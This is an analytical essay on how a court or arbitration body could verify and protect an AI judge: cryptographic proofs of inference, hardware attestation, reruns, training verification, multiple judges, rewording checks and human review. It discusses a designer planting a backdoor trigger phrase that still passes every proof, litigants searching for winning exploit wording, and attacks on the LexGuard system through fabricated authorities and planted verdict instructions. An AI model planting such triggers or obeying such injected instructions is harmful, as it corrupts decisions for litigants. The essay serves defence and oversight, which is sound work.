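In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, the most advanced public system that hides the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), its developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The institution first takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) with the same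 model. Sable, the system Solberg describes, handles longer texts but doesn't hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use for each token | About 32 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
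| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 110 to 500 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two systems measure proving time against different baselines, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Both are slow compared with ordinary use of a model, but a court could afford them. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, and at the same hourly rate a 16,384-token proof costs about 28 cents. At 16,384 tokens, half the work grows with the square of the length, so a file ten times as long, perhaps 400 pages, would take about six hours and cost about $15. That is far less than the AI Arbitrator's $2,500 filing fee. The difficulty is memory, since the 16,384-token proof already used three-quarters of the processor's memory.

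FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, about 750 English words, is too low for almost any lawsuit. Solberg notes that by default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply, which might be enough for a one-word verdict but not for the reasons. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Sable covers every token, including any random choices made from a fixed seed. But its proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model. A court that decided 100,000 cases a year and issued one proof per case would reach that number in about ten weeks.

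An institution that rents its model can't make these proofs, because making them requires the weights. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services and describes the code as an unmaintained research project.

### The model that the proof covers

Both systems prove how a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers behaves. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. These small differences can change a word in the reply, which then affects every later word. Ticong reports that FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model, and none matched its first choice at every position.

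A court could avoid the mismatch by making the whole-number version its official judge, at a small loss of quality. The whole-number models in Solberg scored within 1.7 percentage points of two originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, though another whole-number model predicted ordinary text noticeably less well. The inspectors would have to test the whole-number version too, because a glitch could appear in one version and not the other.

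*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes leaving the ordinary model unchanged and proving a random sample of its calculations, with an allowance for rounding. This should catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because nearly every calculation would be wrong. It suits a court much less well, because on the default settings the guarantee allows just under half the tokens in a reply to break the rules, and changing "dismissed" to "allowed" in an award may take only one. If someone altered one token in a 1,000-token award and the proof checked 105 tokens at random, it would miss the change about nine times in ten.

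### Hardware attestation

In attestation, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software and the model, runs them in a protected area, and uses a key from its manufacturer to sign a statement of what it ran. The contractor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one from 1 March. Attestation avoids the long proving time and works with ordinary decimal arithmetic.

In exchange, as Song points out, the contractor has to trust the chip maker's keys and internal software, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use, for example. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that NVIDIA's own paper on its H100 processor excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises. A company that rents a computer in a guarded data centre may reasonably accept this exclusion, but a litigant who suspects the court or its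 vendor has less reason to, because either may have the machine in its own building. The institution could address this by having an independent body house the machine.

Attestation can also protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on this use with the security firm Pattern Labs. According to noze, a server in their design releases the decryption keys only to a machine whose startup software matches an approved fingerprint. Anthropic described the work as an early sketch. An AI judge's operator could use the same design to make it harder for an employee to copy the weights and sell them to litigants.

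### Rerunning the case

For now, rerunning the case may be the most practical check. The two opposing teams of inspectors already need the weights. They can confirm that their copy matches the March fingerprint, run the contractor's case with the same seed, and compare the awards. Song dismisses reruns for commercial chatbots because customers don't have the weights, but a court's inspectors would have them.

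The judge must give exactly the same answer each time, so it has to use whole numbers or a fixed order of calculation. The contractor has to trust an inspector rather than the court, and it would probably trust the team that contractors chose. The inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen cases. If the court had secretly used another model in 100 of 100,000 cases, rerunning 1,000 would catch at least one about 63% of the time. Cheating is even riskier if a losing party can ask for a rerun.

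### Proving how the vendor trained the judge

All these checks begin with the finished model. A litigant may also want proof that the vendor trained it only on the declared awards and texts.

Nobody can check a leading model simply by repeating its training and comparing the weights, because the runs would differ. Researchers have worked on methods for controlling these differences, known as verifiable training. Zingg and colleagues report that it has worked for models with about 1 billion weights, but the checker needs a lot of computing power.

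In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves copies of the model during training, and a checker repeats only some of the steps between them. Since repeated steps never match the originals perfectly, the checker has to accept small differences, and this tolerance makes forgery easier. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the method isn't robust enough to rely on.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would hide the data and the weights, but Zingg and colleagues think it requires too much computation to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports faster proofs for models with 0.125 billion to 13 billion weights. Proving the calculations it covers took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds for each 512-token challenge, and committing to the largest model would take about half an hour. Even at these speeds, nobody could prove all of a large training run. A trillion tokens would need about two billion such proofs,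 which would take about 8,000 years if done one after another at 130.6 seconds each.

A checker can sample the training instead, but sampling is a poor way to find a backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a thousand random checks of the largest model's training text would have had about a 0.16% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents.

In attested training, a protected chip signs a statement about the data and code it used. This again means trusting the chip maker, and Zingg and colleagues say researchers have shown attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is the stage that insiders could most easily corrupt. The institution could commit to its past awards, fine-tune a known model on a protected chip, and take the random numbers for training from a public source. An outsider could then confirm that nothing else went into fine-tuning,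 though the underlying model might still contain a backdoor.

### Why a backdoored judge passes

Suppose the programmer planted the phrase "as more particularly appears below" before 1 March. The fingerprint then covers the backdoored weights, and the court can honestly prove that those weights turned the filed documents into the award. The contractor runs every check in the table, and they all pass. An appeal court that treats a valid proof as a sign of a sound decision would make the contractor's position worse.

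The proof does narrow the list of suspects by ruling out an intruder who changed the files after 1 March. That leaves the designers, the vendor and anyone who could tamper with the training data. The commitment also preserves the evidence, because the vendor can't remove the backdoor and then present the clean model as the one that decided the case.

Repairs complicate the scheme, since every corrected version needs a new commitment. Kroll and colleagues note that some American election officials have used uncertified voting software because they wanted an urgent fix or a new feature. An AI judge's operator should publish the new commitment and explain the change before using the new version, and name the version in every award. Only one version should be in force at a time, because an operator that committed to 50 versions on the same day could try them all on a case and use the one whose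 result it liked.

### Narrower facts that an institution can prove

An institution can prove the result of a specific test of its judge, but not that the judge is fair in general. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were different. In the roofing case, the court could run the judge a second time with the dates in a sentence instead of a table, and prove whether the subcontractor still won. This roughly doubles the computation needed for the proof, and somebody has to think of the right change to test.

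*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to whole sets of test cases. Its method packages zero-knowledge proofs of a secret model's answers so that outsiders can verify a claim about the model's accuracy or bias without rerunning the test. A court could use this to prove how often claimants with and without lawyers won on the same facts. With 1,600 cases in each group and 4,096 tokens per case, the proofs would cost about $205 at Sable's rate and take one processor about 82 hours. But to keep the weights secret, the court would need a system like FlashProve that could handle texts of that length.

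Even with a proof, the vendor should commit to the judge before an outsider chooses the test cases. A vendor that knows the cases in advance can train its judge to do well on them, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to behave differently during emissions tests. Once the cases are public, the next version of the judge needs new ones.

Programmers can sometimes prove a fact about how the ordinary code around the model behaves on every possible input, through a technique called software verification. Kroll and colleagues report that researchers have verified a whole operating system kernel and that Airbus uses the method for aircraft software. A court could seek a proof that its code passes every page of every exhibit to the model, which would rule out the page cut-off described earlier. But no one can yet prove that a large language model will ignore irrelevant wording on those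 pages.

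## Limiting what an exploit can gain

Nobody can prove that an AI judge ignores irrelevant wording, so an institution should expect litigants to find glitches whether or not it publishes the judge's source code. It can still make glitches harder to find and less likely to win a case, and it can prepare to reverse rulings won by exploiting them.

### Rationing test runs

An institution that offers test access can tie each account to a verified person, cap the number of runs and keep a log. A low cap has a limited effect, because a litigant with ten runs still gets nearly half the gain of one with a thousand.

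Litigants can also pool accounts. If each person gets ten runs, a company with 100 cooperative employees gets 1,000. Counting runs per dispute prevents this, but only if the institution recognises a dispute that is resubmitted with new names, dates and amounts. Software can compare the logged submissions, but it will sometimes wrongly match those of two honest subcontractors who worked on the same building under the same standard contract. Anyone blocked by such a mistake needs a quick way to get the block lifted.

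A cap on runs per dispute still favours whoever has more disputes. If the cap is ten, a contractor with 200 cases a year gets 2,000 runs and can use what it learns in every later case, while a homeowner with one case gets ten. Charging for runs would make this worse. The institution could instead show every result to both parties so that nobody could test a thousand versions unnoticed, but honest parties would then have to show their drafts to their opponents, and many would stop testing.

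A milder measure is to compare each filing with the same party's trial runs. If the filed version did best out of 300 near-identical ones, a human decides the case without seeing the AI judge's answer. The logs of these runs reveal a party's strategy, so someone independent should hold them. This measure does not affect a litigant who practises on a different model.

Advocacy groups need far more runs to test for bias than any sensible cap allows. Detecting a five-point bias against claimants without lawyers takes about 3,200 runs. An independent body should decide who gets wider access, because the institution might refuse its critics.

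An advocacy group could submit its test cases in one large batch and receive only totals, such as a 55% success rate with a lawyer and 50% without. The group would learn about the bias, but a litigant posing as an advocacy group would learn very little about which wording wins. The litigant might submit two batches that differ in a single case and subtract the totals to find that case's result. To prevent this, the institution can add a random error of a few cases to each total. A five-point gap among 1,600 cases is 80 cases, so the error would hardly affect an honest study.

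### Several judges instead of one

Volokh suggests that the legal system could choose several good programs from competing vendors and decide factual questions by their unanimous or supermajority vote. He proposes that governments encourage rival designs through grants or antitrust enforcement, partly so that a replacement is available if one design proves too easy to exploit.

Suppose a court has five judges, and the roofing subcontractor has found wording that always fools one of them and independently fools each of the others with probability *t*. If the court draws one judge at random after the filing, the wording works with probability (1 + 4*t*)/5. If all five vote and the majority decides, the wording must fool at least two of the other four, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *t*)⁴ − 4*t*(1 − *t*)³. The table also shows stricter voting rules.

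| Chance of fooling each other judge (*t*) | One judge drawn at random | Majority of five | At least four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 18% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 97% | 82% | 41% |

The majority vote is safer until *t* reaches about 0.4, and the random draw is safer above that. But a random draw always leaves the litigant at least a 20% chance, which is worth $12,000 on a $60,000 claim. The draw also has to use public randomness so that the court can't pick the judge.

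Stricter votes look much better, but the court has to decide what happens when the judges disagree. If a claim fails unless all five judges allow it, a dishonest contractor can defeat a good claim by fooling one judge. Sending every disagreement to a human judge is fairer, but may create a lot of work for the humans.

Evidence suggests that real models make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, using 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation *φ* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. Nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes and five to about 2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 2.6.

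The nine models together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on only 319 items, and they were wrong on 9% of those. So a unanimity rule would have sent about two-thirds of the items to a human and still let some shared errors through. People disagree on many of these items, so clear legal claims should produce more agreement.

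The models in Kohli's main test were wrong about 32% of the time on average. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, when one model errs, another errs on the same item about 59% of the time. If an exploit that fooled one judge had the same 59% chance of fooling each of the others, independently, the random draw would be safer than the majority vote.

Models also make similar mistakes on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models, compared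 with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These studies measure ordinary mistakes, and a phrase that exploits one model may work on others much less often. A court should therefore measure *t* on its own judges. Inspectors should build exploits for each judge, try them on the others, and check whether the same exploits fool every judge. If 20% of exploits fool all five judges and the rest fool only one, *t* is still 0.2, but a unanimous vote fails 20% of the time instead of 0.2%. A majority vote also fails 20% of the time, which is hardly worse than before.

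Several judges give better protection against a backdoor. A vendor that corrupts its own program has no obvious way to corrupt its competitors' programs, unless they all build on the same underlying model or data. If one of five judges has a backdoor, the other four should reject the subcontractor's claim, and the corrupt vote would matter only in close cases. The main cost is inspection. In the earlier example, inspecting one judge three times a year cost about $770,000, so inspecting five would cost nearly $4 million.

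### Publishing a version after retiring it

An institution can also keep a judge's weights secret while the judge is deciding cases and publish them after replacing it. Outsiders can then look for backdoors and biases that may have affected past decisions, and a rogue designer knows that strangers will eventually examine the work. A litigant who finds a glitch in the old version gains nothing unless the new version shares it.

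*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. For two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on a relative of the other, the figure was 97%. If an institution makes its new judge by lightly fine-tuning the old one, publishing the old weights may reveal most of the new judge's weaknesses.

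Changing vendors may help less than it seems. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on errors more often than models from different companies, but by only about 2 percentage points on that set of questions and 7 on another set that more models had answered. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

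The institution should test the judge's successor before publishing anything. Inspectors could build 100 exploits for the old version and try them on the new one. If none works, probably less than about 3% of exploits of the kinds they tried would carry over. If many work, the institution can wait to publish until it has replaced the judge again.

Delaying publication harms people who lost because of a flaw. In the United States, a party has only three months to challenge an arbitration award, so publishing the code after two years would expose a backdoor too late. An institution that delays publication should therefore extend its own deadlines for reopening cases. An institution that rents its model also needs the vendor's permission to publish.

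### Restating the submissions

A separate program can rewrite both sides' submissions in a plain, uniform style before the AI judge reads them. It turns the subcontractor's table of dates into a sentence and removes the planted phrase "as more particularly appears below". This also helps people who can't afford a good writer.

Suttle and Lillis give some reason to want this. They asked two law graduates to compare arguments by the same four advocate models that their AI judges had heard. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't consider important. The evidence is thin, since the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

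*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes *LexGuard*, a system that goes further than restating. One AI agent reads a criminal case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer. Each extracts facts, such as the defendant's intent or the amount stolen, and links them to passages in the text. A logic program then checks whether the facts satisfy the conditions of each statute.

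Chen and colleagues attacked the system with fabricated authorities, irrelevant expert opinions and instructions to reach a certain verdict. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-5.2 alone and 50% against LexGuard, which used the same model. Turning a case into structured facts before judging it therefore gave only modest protection. The program that extracts the facts also has to read the hostile text, which can mislead it.

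Restating can also change the meaning. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which rewrote scientific papers in different styles, calls keeping the content fixed a central challenge. In one of its examples, "is difficult" becomes "appears challenging". In a contract dispute, the difference between "the contractor agreed" and "the contractor appears to have agreed" could be worth $60,000. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, warns that their tendency toward a positive tone could reverse an argument's position.

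The parties should therefore be able to correct the restatement, as they already can with the AI Arbitrator's summaries. But a litigant could use a correction to put the winning phrase back, so the program should restate the corrections too.

A rogue designer who expects restatement can choose a trigger that any honest restatement must keep, such as a particular invoice number or a claim for $60,417.23.

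### Rewording decided cases

An institution can reword a submission to test whether a result depended on the wording. After the AI judge decides a case, a program writes 20 versions of the submission with the same facts and evidence, and the judge decides each one. If most of them produce a different winner, a person reviews the case before the institution issues the decision.

This check works well against a litigant who searched for a rare phrasing. In the earlier example, the judge changed its verdict on 3% of rephrasings, and the litigant filed one of those. On average, fewer than one of 20 fresh rewordings would win again, so the check would almost certainly catch the exploit. An honest party with a strong case would win on nearly all 20. Close cases would often fail the check too, so the parties in them would wait longer.

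The institution has to allow for the judge's random variation. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI judges that evaluate text. It gave the judges each instruction twice in its original wording and twice in a new wording, and measured how much more often a judge disagreed with itself when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

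Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions, but their method also applies to changes in the text being judged. The changes had the largest effect when judges rated text from 1 to 5 instead of making a choice, which suggests that a court should check the amount of damages as well as the winner. They also warn that the comparison can mislead when a judge often contradicts itself on identical text, because its agreement is already so low that it can't fall much further.

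*Jagged Judges* (2026) measures this baseline with ten identical runs, ten with random characters added to the instructions, and runs with the two sides' arguments in reverse order.

A judge that always gives the same answer would pass all of these tests, so *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also includes changes that should reverse the decision. For the roofing claim, the tester could add a signed change order and check that the subcontractor now wins. In Chen and colleagues' tests of this kind, GPT-5.2 made the appropriate change 74% of the time and LexGuard 84%.

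Rewording is less useful when the glitch depends on a fact that every version keeps, such as the defendant's prestige. The institution can vary some of these facts too. Volokh suggests giving the judge test cases that differ only in a witness's demographic attributes, and clearing its memory between cases.

LexGuard cost about 8 cents a case, so 20 extra runs per case at that price would cost $1.64, or $164,000 a year for a court with 100,000 cases. Full case files would cost more because they are much longer than the texts LexGuard processed.

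### Human review and appeal

A human reviewer can reject an award that the AI judge should never have drafted, but only if the reviewer notices the problem. This can be difficult even without an exploit. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff check requests for default judgment, which a creditor can win when the person it sued doesn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff spend an average of four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen requirements. In an audit of 188 judgments the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10% should have been for less money.

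Worledge and colleagues then asked 66 law students to review such cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Half saw recommendations from an AI assistant, along with quotations from the file. These students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than the others. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where students without the assistant had reached the right answer.

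This is encouraging for ordinary errors when reviewers have time and can see the evidence. It is weaker evidence about exploited drafts, because the assistant answered narrow questions, such as whether the file supported the date of the last payment, and a student could check the quotation in seconds. An award containing a persuasive argument that the contractor waived the change-order requirement takes much longer to check.

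*From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors present in a legal draft, such as an invented citation, from omissions. A reviewer can check a citation against the record, but can discover that the draft omits a decisive document only by redoing the work.

Reviewers also have a reason to leave drafts alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An arbitrator can sign a draft in a moment but may need a day to rewrite it. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research finding that an initial figure can pull judges' later estimates towards it, so an arbitrator who first reads a draft award of $60,000 may find it harder to award nothing.

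An institution can reduce these effects by having the arbitrator read the submissions and record a provisional result before opening the draft. This would offset some of the cost savings that make an AI judge attractive. The American Arbitration Association advertises savings of 35% to 45% for the AI Arbitrator.

The institution doesn't say how often its arbitrators change a draft, and that figure would be hard to interpret because a low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them closely. A better test is to put known errors into some drafts, count how many the arbitrators catch, and correct the rest before any award goes out. Airports test their staff in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. With 100 planted errors, the institution could estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

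Even weak review can limit repeated use of a glitch. If arbitrators catch 10% of exploited drafts, a law firm has only a 12% chance of using the same phrase 20 times without anyone noticing. But an arbitrator who quietly corrects a draft doesn't alert anyone else, so the institution should require a short reason for every change of result and look for patterns.

An appeal brings in someone with a strong motive to find the error. The appeal judge should be human and should decide the case before reading the AI judge's reasons. If 10% of the losers in 100,000 cases appealed and each appeal took four hours, the court would need about 24 full-time judges. Many people who wrongly lose would never appeal. Worledge and colleagues report that defendants in Los Angeles respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. The court should therefore also send a random sample of all decisions to human judges.

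### After someone finds a flaw

The institution should first preserve the AI judge, its logs and the original submissions, then suspend the judge for some or all cases. A court with 100,000 cases a year receives about 8,000 a month, more than its human judges could take on at short notice. Volokh's spare design would help here, provided that inspectors have already checked that it doesn't share the flaw.

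A filter that blocks the winning phrase is a poor repair, because a similar phrase may work just as well. Before the judge goes back into use, inspectors should test many variations of the exploit and check that the repair hasn't made the judge reject honest claims with similar wording.

The institution should notify everyone whose case the flaw may have affected, even if the repair isn't complete. It can tell them their cases are under review and pause their deadlines without revealing the exploit's wording. For people who lost without a lawyer, the institution should either explain in the notice what to do or reopen their cases without waiting for a request.

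To find the cases an exploit may have decided, the institution can rerun old cases without the suspicious feature. Suppose the flawed judge decided 50,000 cases, and 5,000 of them contained a table of dates. The institution replaces each table with a sentence and runs the same version of the judge again. If the judge changes its answer by chance in 2% of reruns, about 100 results will change even if the tables had no effect, so the institution should run both forms of each case 20 times and look for a consistent difference. A human judge then rehears the cases in which the table seems to have decided the result. An institution that rents its model can do this only if the vendor keeps the old version available, which the contract should require.

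A subcontractor who used a table for clarity has committed no fraud, and may already have spent the $60,000. But the contractor still lost a case it should have won. The institution should reopen such cases whatever the winner intended, and penalize only those who exploited the glitch knowingly. Existing law may not allow this. US federal courts normally give a party at most a year to reopen a judgment because of an opponent's fraud, and this case involves no fraud. A court therefore needs a rule that lets it reopen these cases before it starts using an AI judge, and an arbitration provider needs the parties' agreement in advance.

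For small claims, the institution could compensate the loser and let the winner keep the money. For the secret judge in the earlier example, full compensation would cost $2 million a year. Criminal cases need a rehearing or an acquittal, and sometimes there are many of them. British prosecutors used evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. Individual appeals took so long that Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk in 2024.
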